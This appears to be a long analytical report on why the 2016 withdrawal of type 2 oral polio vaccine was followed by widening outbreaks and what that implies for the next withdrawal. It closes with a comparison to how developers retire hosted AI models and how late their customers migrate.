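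In Congo, for example, laboratories found 26 separate vaccine-derived type 2 strains in the eight years after the switch. Of these, 22 came from live vaccine used inside the country, including, for the earliest strains, trivalent vaccine from before the switch. Health workers stopped the spread of about 70% of the strains, but new ones kept appearing, and children were paralysed in 70 of the 96 months.

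Macklin and colleagues called this a "paradoxical situation", since GPEI could neither control the outbreaks without the live vaccine nor use it without risking more of them. But its two options were not equally bad. In 2017 Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens modelled the chance that outbreaks would get so far out of control that countries had to resume using the oral vaccine routinely:

| Response to outbreaks | Chance of having to resume |
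|---|---|
| Live vaccine for up to five years after withdrawal | Under 6% |
| Live vaccine for one year at most, then injected vaccine | Over 60% |
| No response | Over 85% |

An established outbreak virus spreads more easily and paralyses more often than fresh vaccine virus, which is why using the live vaccine gave better results in the model. The 6% figure now looks far too optimistic. But it was based on the assumption that countries would respond as planned, and *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies* notes that early studies had warned of a higher risk if they did not. *Polio endgame risks and the possibility of restarting the use of oral poliovirus vaccine* (Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) found that outbreaks would probably become uncontrollable once a withdrawn type had paralysed around 5,000 people. By the November 2025 counts, type 2 had paralysed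 at most about 4,000.

### Too small, too late or too patchy

Molodecky and Sutter looked at every detection of vaccine-derived type 2 virus since the switch, in paralysed children and in sewage, and asked what health workers had done about it. They used three labels:

- *Insufficient quality*: the province had already held at least two campaigns with live type 2 vaccine in the previous six months, and the virus was still there.
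- *Insufficient scope*: the country had held at least two such campaigns in that time, but not in the province where the virus turned up.
- *Insufficient timing*: more than three months passed between the report to headquarters and the next campaign in the province.

In the fourth year, when cases rose more than sixfold, 26% of detections pointed to poor quality, 42% to insufficient scope and 44% to late timing. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a detection could point to late timing as well as to either poor quality or insufficient scope.

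Late laboratory results caused some of the delay. Cooper and colleagues describe a child in South Darfur, Sudan, who became paralysed in March 2020. The pandemic delayed shipping, the laboratory did not confirm the virus until August, and vaccination began in October. In Yemen, 71% of detections after the switch took more than three months to reach headquarters.

Poor campaigns also had ordinary causes. The evaluators say money often reached the province or district but not the vaccinators, who needed it on the first day to travel to remote areas. Some campaigns began before the country was ready or relied on badly trained staff. Many of these countries had once run campaigns good enough to eliminate wild polio.

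The evaluators conclude that problems with the scope and timing of campaigns did more damage than poor quality. Their method is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because it can detect poor quality only in places that have held two recent campaigns. Where GPEI ran few campaigns, nobody can tell how good further ones would have been.

Cooper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They built a statistical model to predict which African provinces and districts were likely to report cases in the next six months, then compared its predictions with the campaigns that took place. From 2017 to 2020, campaigns covered only 11% of at-risk children within six months and 56% within a year. In every half-year, including those before the pandemic, fewer than a fifth of the at-risk areas held a campaign within six months.

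The model also suggests that campaigns worked where they took place, and that one reaching 70% of children cut the odds of a province reporting cases by a factor of about 15. To bring the risk down across Africa, health workers would have needed 129 million doses in the first half of 2020, but they received 19 million. With 129 million, the model predicts that about 20 provinces or districts would have reported spread later that year instead of 121. These estimates are based on past associations and assume that campaigns would reach 80% of children. At 50% coverage, health workers would have needed an estimated 140 million doses.

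### Why some countries stopped their outbreaks

Pakistan and Syria ended their first outbreaks within about a year of detecting them. Nigeria and Congo did not get rid of the virus. The evaluators' annex gives figures for all four up to April 2024:

| | Syria | Pakistan | Nigeria | Congo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children paralysed | 74 | 164 | 632 | 727 |
| Doses of live type 2 vaccine | 17 million | 282 million | 1,123 million | 259 million |
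| Doses of injected vaccine in campaigns | 1.7 million | 11 million | 37 million | None |
| Detections showing poor quality | 1% | 68% | 57% | 13% |
| Detections showing insufficient scope | 0% | 19% | 41% | 58% |
| Detections showing late timing | 18% | 15% | 19% | 46% |

Congo's main problem was that vaccination campaigns missed the places where the virus was. Responses were small and often started late. Sewage testing did little to help find the virus. Of more than 2,000 samples collected after the switch, only 2.5% contained vaccine-derived type 2 virus, although it was paralysing children in most months.

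Pakistan has the highest share of detections classed under poor quality, yet it stopped the virus twice, in 2017 and 2021. The high share is partly an effect of the labels, because a country that runs repeated campaigns almost everywhere will find most of its remaining virus in places it has recently vaccinated. Virus that persists after several more rounds, as it did in Nigeria, is a better sign of a failing campaign.

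Molodecky and Sutter credit both successes partly to the original response guidelines, which Pakistan and Syria followed closely, running many large campaigns with live and injected vaccine. Syria did this during a civil war. Its first campaigns with live type 2 vaccine did not start until early summer 2017, several months after the virus first paralysed a child there, but the outbreak was over by September.

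Pakistan also benefited from still having the vaccinators, supervisors and local knowledge it had kept to fight wild polio, which was still present there. Nigeria had its last case of wild polio in 2016, and GPEI then began winding down its work there, including the preventive campaigns that had kept staff in practice. The evaluators also mention that lockdowns may have slowed the virus in Pakistan and Afghanistan during the second outbreak. Even so, the two countries needed two years to end the outbreak that began in 2019.

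The size of the first response doesn't explain the difference. Blake and colleagues report that Pakistan's initial campaign used only 600,000 doses, and laboratories kept finding vaccine virus outside the area it covered, including across the border in Kandahar. Nigeria's early campaigns used between 2 million and 50 million doses each, and laboratories found little vaccine virus outside the vaccinated areas.

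The sources also disagree about when things went wrong. Molodecky and Sutter write that if health workers had stopped the early outbreaks in Nigeria and Congo, the story of the switch would be very different. Macklin and colleagues, who included Sutter, say that health workers quickly controlled all six first-year outbreaks, including two in Nigeria and two in Congo. In their account, the trouble began in the second year, when a Nigerian strain that had started after the switch spread to seven other countries.

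Both accounts fit the view that health workers in these countries could end a particular strain but not keep the area free of type 2 virus. A programme can end most of its outbreaks and still fail badly if one of the others spreads across a continent. By 2024 Nigeria had ended 12 of its 14 strains, all of which came from vaccine used in the country, but one of the two remaining was the lineage from July 2020 that has paralysed more than 760 children in 15 countries.

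### How the reserve shrank the response

GPEI had planned its reserve for a few short outbreaks, and only 100 million doses were in vials at the time of the switch. By early 2018 it had distributed 126 million doses to 11 countries, according to *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation*. It had to hire manufacturers to fill more vials from the stored bulk vaccine, which it could not replace.

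In mid-2017 GPEI changed its response guidelines, halving both the number of campaigns per outbreak and their minimum size. It also dropped the injected vaccine, which the original guidelines had included in the second campaign. Research on how well the outbreak vaccine worked supported running fewer campaigns, but not smaller ones. GPEI made them smaller mainly because it was short of vaccine, even though experts already knew that campaigns would have to grow as more children became susceptible.

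GPEI instead told countries that smaller campaigns would reduce the risk of seeding new outbreaks, and that injected vaccine was for routine vaccination only. An advisory group also tightly controlled each release of the live vaccine. Molodecky and Sutter say this confused national health officials and made it harder for them to propose adequate campaigns.

The seeding argument had some merit, because every additional vaccinated child sheds virus, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that larger campaigns could cause more outbreaks. But a small campaign has the same risk at its edges, where vaccine virus reaches unvaccinated children, and it also leaves the outbreak virus spreading outside the campaign area. In Congo, where responses shrank most, new strains emerged while the old ones kept spreading.

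Saving vaccine in this way ended up using more of it. By the end of 2025, GPEI had released over 3.5 billion doses of type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks in 52 countries, nearly seven times the original reserve. Larger campaigns in the first three years would have emptied the reserve sooner, and they might also have failed where vaccinators kept missing the same children. But they would have taken place while most older children were immune, which was GPEI's best chance of stopping the outbreaks.

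### Waiting for a better vaccine

GPEI had begun developing a safer outbreak vaccine in 2010. Scientists altered the genome of the type 2 vaccine strain so that it would be less likely to regain the ability to paralyse, while still producing immunity in the gut. WHO gave the new vaccine, novel oral polio vaccine type 2 (nOPV2), an emergency listing in November 2020, and countries began using it in March 2021.

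The prospect of a better vaccine, nOPV2, made some outbreaks worse. GPEI had spent years warning countries about the old outbreak vaccine, and many governments decided to wait for the new one. Supplies were short when it arrived, so they waited longer. Molodecky and Sutter say this let the virus spread in the fourth and fifth years after the switch, especially in Africa. Over the period since the switch, more than half of detections in Benin, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal had no local campaign within three months, though waiting for nOPV2 was only one of the reasons.

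A government had an understandable reason to wait. If it used the old vaccine and seeded an outbreak, people would blame the vaccination campaign, but they might not blame the government for virus that was already there. However, modelling by Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens had suggested that leaving an outbreak alone was more dangerous than using the old vaccine, and the virus spread to other countries while governments waited.

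The new vaccine, nOPV2, has also caused outbreaks. Molodecky and Sutter counted at least 15 outbreaks in ten countries, with 94 children paralysed, by 15 May 2024. They criticise GPEI for treating nOPV2 as a "magic bullet" that would make up for weak campaigns.

Even so, nOPV2 appears to be considerably safer than the vaccine it replaced. Macklin and colleagues linked 27 outbreaks to a little over 300 million doses of the old vaccine. Countries have used far more nOPV2 and have seen fewer new outbreaks from it, although laboratories may find more. The 94 cases are few beside the 1,359 that vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused in the sixth and seventh years alone. Most of the paralysis since 2021 has therefore come from strains that began with the old vaccines and that health workers had not stopped. This supports the evaluators' view that continued spread is a bigger problem than new seeding.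 A more stable vaccine causes fewer new outbreaks per campaign, but campaigns still have to reach children to end the existing ones.

### Egypt's outbreak without paralysis

A long type 2 outbreak in Egypt paralysed no children. Laboratories found vaccine-derived virus in 31 sewage samples from around the country between 2020 and 2022. Egypt held four national campaigns with live type 2 vaccine, plus extra ones in some areas, using 123 million doses. The campaigns were not good enough to stop the virus quickly, and they seeded new strains.

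In Congo, failures like these led to more than 700 cases. The evaluators attribute the difference between Congo and Egypt to routine vaccination, including the injected polio vaccine, which reached nearly all Egyptian children but as few as 38% in Congo. Cooper and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. They found that paralysis cases fell by about a fifth for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of African children protected by the injected vaccine, but they found no evidence that the vaccine slowed the spread of the virus.

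Other countries with high coverage had similar experiences without using any live type 2 vaccine. Laboratories detected the virus in 55 sewage samples in Israel and 30 in the United States, and each country had one case of paralysis. Britain had six positive samples and no cases.

High coverage with the injected vaccine thus gave Egypt time to correct its mistakes before any children were paralysed. People who carry the virus without symptoms can still take it to a country where few children are vaccinated. High coverage also made the spread harder to see, because there were no paralysed children to alert doctors and Egypt had to rely on sewage tests to detect the virus.

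## Judging the result and planning the next withdrawal

Roland Sutter helped plan the switch while at WHO, wrote an article for GPEI calling it a success, and later co-wrote the evaluation that called it a failure. Much had happened in between, but he was also judging the switch by a different standard.

### From success to failure

The early papers mostly judged how well countries had carried out the withdrawal. In 2017 Farrell and colleagues praised the monitoring, and Diop and colleagues considered the withdrawal a success. In *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*, Sutter called it "a major programmatic achievement". He wrote that it had reduced vaccine-derived virus and vaccine-associated paralysis as intended, citing Blake and colleagues' analysis of samples from the first 15 months. But he warned that outbreaks in Congo, Nigeria and the Horn of Africa were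 proving very difficult to end.

In 2024 Molodecky and Sutter wrote that the switch "must be judged on outcome and not on effort", though they also described it as one of the largest coordinated public health efforts in history. These views are partly compatible, since nearly every country stopped using the old vaccine on time but the outbreaks then got worse. Sutter's article went too far in treating 15 months of samples as evidence of the final outcome. The samples showed that the vaccine virus was becoming rarer, but they could not show that health workers would end the outbreaks.

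The switch failed to meet GPEI's stated goal of preventing all disease and spread from type 2 poliovirus. Of the 15 countries that had type 2 outbreak cases in the six years before the switch, only India and Myanmar stayed free of the virus afterwards, and they had reported just three of those cases between them.

The evaluators count anything short of complete success as failure. They point out that eradicating wild polio is still considered an unachieved goal, even though cases have fallen by more than 99.9%. By that standard, ten type 2 cases a year would also have been a failure. Their verdict therefore doesn't settle whether children would have been better off if countries had kept the trivalent vaccine.

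### How the evaluators worked

GPEI's Strategy Committee commissioned the evaluation in August 2023, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a GPEI partner, paid for it. A sounding board of seven polio experts reviewed Molodecky and Sutter's assessment of each condition and their lessons for the next withdrawal. The evaluators also invited public comment near the beginning and end of their work, and presented preliminary findings to SAGE, donors and each GPEI partner.

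This method can identify the conditions GPEI missed, but it can't measure how many cases each one caused. It also relies partly on standards set years after the event. Calling weak outbreak response the "single overriding cause" is a judgement, but a well-supported one, because countries with similar problems had very different results depending on how they responded.

They have less evidence for their other main cause, that GPEI's leaders were unable to recognise how serious the problem was. They infer this mostly from the lack of a formal review or a major change of strategy as cases rose. The foreword to GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* gives some support. According to the foreword, the revision that made eliminating vaccine-derived type 2 virus a goal alongside eradicating wild type 1 came in 2022, six years after the switch.

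The evaluators describe themselves as external to GPEI, but both had worked on the switch. Sutter helped manage WHO's polio department from 2002 to 2019 and was responsible for policy, including the withdrawal of type 2. Molodecky worked on estimates of immunity before the switch and served on GPEI's task team on the risks of withdrawal. Peter Figueroa, a member of the sounding board, chaired SAGE's polio working group in 2014 and 2015, when SAGE was clarifying the conditions for the switch and confirming its date.

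These ties might be expected to make them lenient, so their harsh verdict is more credible. They also criticised work close to their own, including the immunity estimates and the containment rules. But their history may have made them less likely to ask whether withdrawing type 2 was right. GPEI had asked them to explain why the outbreaks persisted, and they did not compare the switch with continued use of trivalent vaccine. Their praise for Pakistan also deserves some caution, because Molodecky had modelled the 2019 outbreak there to guide the response, and another board member, Rana Muhammad Safdar, had led that response.

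### The draft and GPEI's reply

*Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV) to bivalent* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), a draft dated 29 April, used stronger language than the final report five months later.

| Subject | April draft | September report |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | "an unqualified failure" | "a failure" |
| GPEI's leaders | "inability or unwillingness" to see the problem | "inability" |
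| The rise in cases after the third year | "point of no return" | "turning point" |
| A formal review in year two or three | "would have ensured" correction | "could have ensured" correction |

The most important change was dropping "unwillingness", which had accused GPEI's leaders of choosing not to act. The final report says instead that GPEI found it difficult to correct course quickly because it had no benchmarks or planned evaluation. This explanation is easier to defend because the evaluators present no evidence about the leaders' motives. They also cut the draft's praise for GPEI's "excellent planning and implementation".

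In its published reply, GPEI accepted "shortcomings in the implementation of the mitigation measures" and agreed that these had increased cases and outbreaks. It also agreed that immunity in some places had been lower than estimated, vaccine had been in short supply and some campaigns had been poor. But it defended the decision to withdraw type 2 as based on the best evidence available at the time, and it did not call the switch a failure or answer the criticism of its leaders.

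GPEI pointed out that it had set up a task team at the time of the switch to monitor the risks, apparently the one on which Molodecky served. But nobody had decided what result would require GPEI to change its plan.

### No definition of failure

According to the evaluators' annex, GPEI's plan had no definition of failure, no alternative plan and no detailed risk analysis. GPEI's leadership then changed during the critical period, and the new leaders had no guidance on when to do something different. SAGE and its polio working group each usually met twice a year but did not identify these gaps.

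For the next withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to define in advance what counts as success and failure, and what it will do if the withdrawal fails. They also want GPEI to commission a second plan from critics, evaluate progress every three months, and decide at the end of the second year whether the withdrawal has succeeded.

Two years is probably too early for a final decision, because cases didn't rise sharply until the fourth year after the 2016 switch. The evaluators describe the first two years as promising, so a review based on cases might well have declared the switch a success at that point. Even the third year's 84 cases were only about 34 above the earlier yearly average, and removing type 2 was expected to prevent more than 34 cases of vaccine-associated paralysis each year.

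The time health workers took to end outbreaks would have given an earlier warning. The evaluators want GPEI to prove, before the next withdrawal, that it can end persistent outbreaks within six months. GPEI could apply a similar test after the withdrawal, as long as it counted all vaccine-derived virus of the withdrawn type in a country together. Congo might have passed a test that followed each strain separately, because health workers there ended most strains while new ones kept appearing. Sutter's article shows that GPEI already knew these outbreaks were hard to stop while it was calling the switch a success.

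A review also needs to lead to action. In 2018 GPEI could have ordered more outbreak vaccine and planned larger campaigns, but defining failure would have been most useful if GPEI had also kept the option of returning to the trivalent vaccine.

### Would keeping the old vaccine have been better?

On a rough comparison, the switch as carried out appears to have left more children paralysed than it spared. Vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks caused more than 3,300 cases in eight years, about 2,900 more than the 400 or so expected at the earlier rate of about 50 a year. Type 2 was responsible for up to 38% of the 200 to 400 yearly cases of vaccine-associated paralysis, so removing it would have prevented about 600 to 1,200 cases over the same period.

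These numbers are uncertain because estimates of vaccine-associated paralysis vary widely. The top of the broadest range cited earlier, 1,018 cases a year, would give about 3,100 type 2 cases over eight years, enough to cancel out the excess. But the switch did not prevent all such paralysis, because health workers kept giving live type 2 vaccine (mostly nOPV2 since 2021) in outbreak campaigns.

Outbreaks might have increased even without the switch. Molodecky and Sutter write that outbreaks would have increased because GPEI was running fewer preventive campaigns. The pandemic then disrupted routine vaccination. For keeping the old vaccine to have led to as many cases as the switch did, outbreaks under it would have had to cause roughly 260 to 340 cases a year, five to seven times the earlier rate. This seems unlikely, because routine services would still have been giving most infants live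 type 2 vaccine, but nobody can rule it out from the case counts alone.

The injected vaccine complicates the comparison further, since it prevented some of the paralysis that outbreaks would otherwise have caused. In their annex, the evaluators cite modelling to claim that over 50,000 children "were likely protected" despite the shortage. If this means that the vaccine saved 50,000 children from paralysis, the outbreaks would have paralysed about 16 times as many without it. The African analysis by Cooper and colleagues suggests a much smaller effect. At the level of protection they estimated for early 2020, the injected vaccine would have cut cases by slightly more than half. Countries could have added the injected vaccine while keeping the trivalent one, so the injected vaccine's benefits don't count in favour of withdrawing type 2.

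A proper answer requires a model that simulates both choices with the same campaigns, injected vaccine and pandemic. The modelling by Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens described earlier compares ways of fighting outbreaks after a withdrawal, so it does not do this. The rough comparison also leaves out the cost of fighting the outbreaks and the better protection that bivalent vaccine gave against types 1 and 3.

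Above all, the comparison covers only the switch as GPEI and governments carried it out. With a better outbreak response, the same withdrawal might have led to much less paralysis than keeping the trivalent vaccine. The evidence supports calling the switch a failure and suggests that keeping the trivalent vaccine would have led to less paralysis over those eight years, but it does not show that withdrawing type 2 was bound to fail.

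### What the evaluators want before the next withdrawal

GPEI plans to withdraw the bivalent vaccine after wild polio is gone, which would end routine use of live polio vaccine altogether. Molodecky and Sutter propose two triggers. The certification commission must confirm that wild poliovirus is eradicated, and no persistent vaccine-derived outbreak of any type may remain. They add ten prerequisites:

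| Area | What should be in place |
|---|---|
| Vaccine supply | 1. A reserve large enough for the worst case |
| | 2. A commitment to buy outbreak vaccine for more than five years, restarting after each outbreak |
| | 3. Looser containment rules until type 2 is eradicated |
| Immunity and response | 4. Preventive campaigns with clear targets for immunity |
| | 5. Realistic outbreak procedures, with money for the worst case |
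| | 6. Vaccine, funding and approvals arranged in advance for Yemen, eastern Congo, northern Nigeria and Somalia |
| Routine vaccination | 7. Coverage above the threshold for herd immunity |
| | 8. nOPV2 in the routine schedules of the highest-risk countries |
| | 9. Faster introduction of a six-in-one vaccine that includes the injected polio vaccine |
| Surveillance | 10. Faster and more sensitive detection |

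Most of these conditions directly address something that went wrong after 2016, but few include numbers. GPEI could again argue over whether it had met a condition, as it did over "no persistent outbreaks".

The condition on routine coverage also conflicts with the evaluators' own advice. Because GPEI had missed its earlier coverage target, they advise it in their annex not to set unrealistic goals in areas it doesn't control. In 2022 only 62% of infants in Nigeria and 42% in Somalia received a first dose of injected vaccine. Herd immunity is an even harder target, because even full coverage with that vaccine might not stop the virus spreading where sanitation is poor.

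Adding nOPV2 to routine schedules would partly reverse the switch in the countries where it went worst. Children there would again receive live type 2 vaccine from birth, which could close the gap in gut immunity. The vaccine virus could also spread to neighbouring countries, although GPEI assumes nOPV2 is only about a fifth as likely to start an outbreak as the old strain.

Failure would do more harm next time because type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does. If type 1 had infected as many people as type 2 did after the switch, it might have paralysed around 33,000 children. The number in a future failure could be lower, since more children now receive the injected vaccine and doctors would notice a type 1 outbreak sooner.

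### A timetable that keeps slipping

In 2024 Molodecky and Sutter estimated that meeting the conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort. The certification commission reached a similar view in November 2025. It concluded that health workers were highly unlikely to stop wild type 1 by the end of 2026, and that even if they did, it could not certify eradication before 2029 (GPEI, *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*). The virus was still spreading throughout Pakistan and in southern Afghanistan, and Afghanistan had been unable to hold house-to-house campaigns since October 2024.

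WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, March 2026* (2026) reports that SAGE also noted that the withdrawal of bivalent vaccine might be late because key triggers were unmet, and encouraged GPEI to work out contingency measures. SAGE was concerned that Nigeria had not stopped vaccine-derived type 2 virus despite repeated nOPV2 campaigns.

In its August 2026 stockpile strategy, GPEI kept the end of 2027 as its target for certifying the eradication of wild poliovirus type 1, at least a year earlier than the certifying commission considers possible. An optimistic target can help raise money and keep manufacturers interested, but it is a poor basis for choosing a withdrawal date.

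GPEI has changed its approach to the outbreak reserve. The reserve must now be in place before countries stop using bivalent vaccine, and GPEI reviews its forecasts every year. For type 2, it usually plans for more demand than 90% of its simulations predict. It intends to hold the following vaccine for types 1 and 3, at an estimated cost of $233 million:

| Vaccine | Doses in bulk | Doses in vials |
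|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Type 3 | 500 million | 50 million |

The type 1 reserve would be about twice as large as the type 2 reserve of 2016, but with the same number of doses ready to use. Health workers used roughly 700 million doses of type 2 vaccine in the first five years after the switch, and would have used more without shortages. The planned reserve might therefore last long enough for manufacturers to make more, provided they were still in production. They may not be, because stricter containment rules will apply to types 1 and 3 after the withdrawal, as they did to type 2.

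GPEI also has to decide which outbreak vaccine to store. More stable versions of the type 1 and type 3 vaccines are in development, but SAGE does not expect developers to submit them to regulators until 2030 or 2031. GPEI thinks they could be available by the end of 2028 and early 2029 if WHO allows emergency use on limited trial data. Otherwise, it expects WHO approval in late 2030 for type 1 and late 2031 for type 3. GPEI may therefore start by storing the older Sabin strains, whereas Molodecky and Sutter want the new vaccines ready before the withdrawal. If GPEI goes ahead without them, health workers will again have to fight outbreaks with the strains GPEI has just withdrawn. Waiting for the new vaccines would mean more years of paralysis cases caused by the bivalent vaccine.

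The stockpile strategy still refers to a "global synchronized withdrawal", although the evaluators suggested going region by region. Some countries may reduce their use of live vaccine before then. In March 2026 SAGE concluded that countries could cut bivalent doses to two if they already gave at least three injected doses in a child's first year and WHO had rated them as having medium or high readiness to rely on the injected vaccine alone. The change should come a year after the third injected dose is introduced. Countries where polio is endemic or the risk is high should keep all their bivalent doses.

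Under this schedule, children receive an injected dose before their first live one, which lowers the risk that the live vaccine will paralyse them. Every country would still use some live vaccine until the common date, but those at lower risk would have less to give up. Molodecky and Sutter go further and write that high enough coverage with the injected vaccine "would make any future switch irrelevant". That may be true of paralysis in countries that achieve such coverage, but the virus could still spread through them to countries that don't.

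## Retiring an AI model that its developer hosts

GPEI depended on the governments of 155 countries and territories to stop using the trivalent vaccine, and then had to search refrigerators for leftover stock. The developer of a hosted AI model can shut it off for every customer at once, so no one can keep using it. However, customers who have not prepared for the change may find that their own products stop working.

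### What happens on retirement day

People use a hosted model either through the developer's app, such as ChatGPT, or through other companies' software. App users pick a model from a menu, and the developer retires a model by removing it from the menu. Other companies' software sends text and the name of a model to the developer through an application programming interface (API) and receives that model's answer. From the day the developer retires the model, requests using its name fail.

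According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request for a retired Claude model fails with a "404" error, the code web servers use for a missing page. Depending on how their programmers planned for errors, some products then visibly stop working, while others hide the error and keep running, but work badly. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

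Google often redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026 and are billed at that model's price. Redirection keeps many programs running, but Google warned that some settings they send would no longer work. Programs that keep running may also start giving different answers without anyone noticing.

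Redirecting requests to a replacement has a clear advantage when a model is dangerous, because users get the new model as soon as they lose the old one. In the polio switch, clinics still waiting for the bivalent vaccine had a reason to keep the old vaccine. A developer that can redirect requests will face less pressure to postpone a retirement.

Retiring a hosted model ends access everywhere at the same moment, apart from exceptions that the companies themselves created. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the services it operates. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude models, sets its own dates, and so does Google for the Claude models it manages. OpenAI sells some customers dedicated computing capacity on which they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. A developer retiring a model for safety would also have to close each of these routes, which resemble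 the vaccine vials left over after the 2016 switch, except that the developer knows where they are.

Stopping the computers takes little time. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can halt a running job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It described this as one of its safeguards for frontier models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Retiring a public model takes months because customers need time, and the companies disagree about how much time they need.

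### Notice periods on paper and in practice

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 183 days; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 92 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days; Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | An earliest possible shutdown date for stable models, at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

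OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, about half the minimum in its policy. The policy allows less notice where safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI gives neither reason in its schedule.

Anthropic's notice periods have not followed a steady trend. The company gave 63 days' notice for its first models in 2024, about six months for those it deprecated in the first half of 2025, and 60 to 62 days for every model it has deprecated since December 2025. It promises not to retire a new model before a certain date, usually a year after release, so a customer who adopts a model ten months after release may have only two months of use left.

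Google's practice varies most. According to Google's log, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it on 8 October and was redirecting requests the same day. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model. On 1 December it announced that it would redirect requests for Argon from 15 December, two months after the release.

Google also changes its retirement dates, which causes trouble for companies that have passed them on. Soracom's *[Correction] Google Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Gemini 2.5 Flash remain available* (2026) withdrew an earlier warning to customers that both models would disappear from the company's automation tool on 17 June. In September Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users but said they were not deprecated, then deprecated two of them six weeks later. For the polio switch, officials considered a firm date crucial to persuading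 countries to prepare.

### How late most developers move

Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, measured how ready customers are by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub records each saved change, called a commit, with its date and a short message from the programmer. Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects that seemed to concern retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or services that the companies had already shut down.

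Two graduate researchers then independently checked 300 of the matched commits by hand. They agreed that only 62% moved a program away from a retired model. The rest included updates to lists of models and changes that merely mentioned the model's name. False matches were more common among commits dated before a shutdown, so Kim adjusted the results for this.

After the adjustment, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). Only 9% of the late moves came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were late as often as obscure ones. Experience did not seem to make projects late less often. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of moves were late the first time and 73% on later occasions, although the later moves came sooner.

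The late share varied greatly from one retirement to another. These figures are unadjusted:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
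| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Only some late changes were responses to a failure. Of the genuine late changes, the two checkers classed 40% as repairs to live products, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. About a third of all the moves were therefore repairs after a shutdown (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33). Many of the late projects were probably not in use, so Kim goes too far in concluding that a retired model typically leaves an application broken for weeks. But some programmers may have repaired a fault without saying so in the message.

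The study has one author and covers only public code on GitHub. Firms that keep their code private may be better organised. Kim also searched for phrases such as "model_not_found", which is part of the error message, so the search would find late changes more readily than early ones. But projects that broke and were never repaired do not appear at all. The 82% is best read as strong evidence that late changes are common, but a poor estimate of how many commercial products fail.

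Most of the late projects could have moved easily. The typical app that only sends text to a model needed six new lines of code. Apps with fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, needed a median of 693. Yet the apps that needed the most work were late about as often as the simple ones.

Many programmers apparently did not know that a retirement was coming, and several wrote that they had learned of it from the error. The warning email goes to whoever opened the account, who may be a contractor. Kim suggests putting the warning in the API's replies, so that it reaches the running program. OpenAI now lets software look up a model's shutdown date, and Anthropic lets customers download a record of which models they use, but either way someone has to think to check.

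A developer that hosts an AI model can see every request for the old model, whereas monitors of the 2016 vaccine switch visited 24% of health facilities. But the developer sees only its direct customers, not the products they have built the model into.

### How much longer notice would help

Kim also fitted a formula that relates the notice period to the odds that a change is late, which are the share of changes that are late divided by the share that are on time. In the version adjusted for false matches, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.36, so tripling the notice multiplies the odds by 3 to the power −1.36, or about 0.22.

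Anthropic's customers had an adjusted late share of 89%. Taking that as the figure for 60 days' notice, the formula gives the following for 180 days:

odds at 60 days = 0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.09

odds at 180 days = 8.09 × 3^(−1.36) ≈ 1.82

late share at 180 days = 1.82 / (1 + 1.82) ≈ 65%

By the same calculation, a year's notice would reduce the late share to about 41%. Getting it down to 10% would require nearly four years' notice, which is longer than many models have existed and far outside the range of Kim's data.

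Even the 65% is probably too low. Four retirements in the table had about six months' notice, and across those four, about 80% of the changes that followed were late. The formula gives a lower figure largely because of one unusual case, the Assistants API. Customers used this set of tools to build applications, so they had to rewrite part of their software to leave it. Kim points out that this may have made them plan ahead.

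Kim also measured the Assistants API too soon. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026, and the data end in September. By then, about 30 of the 217 changes (14%) had come after the shutdown. If only 27% of late changes arrive in the first month, as they did across all the retirements, about 110 will eventually be late, compared with 187 on time. By this rough correction, the late share would rise from 14% to about 37%.

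A year's notice appears to help a great deal, but there is only weak evidence that six months is much better than two. A year was also enough for most governments before the polio switch, but they had committees to use that time, whereas most software projects have nobody assigned to watch for retirements.

Developers have little commercial reason to give more notice, because short notice saves computing capacity and loses them few customers. In Kim's data, only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different company, and customers whose products had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

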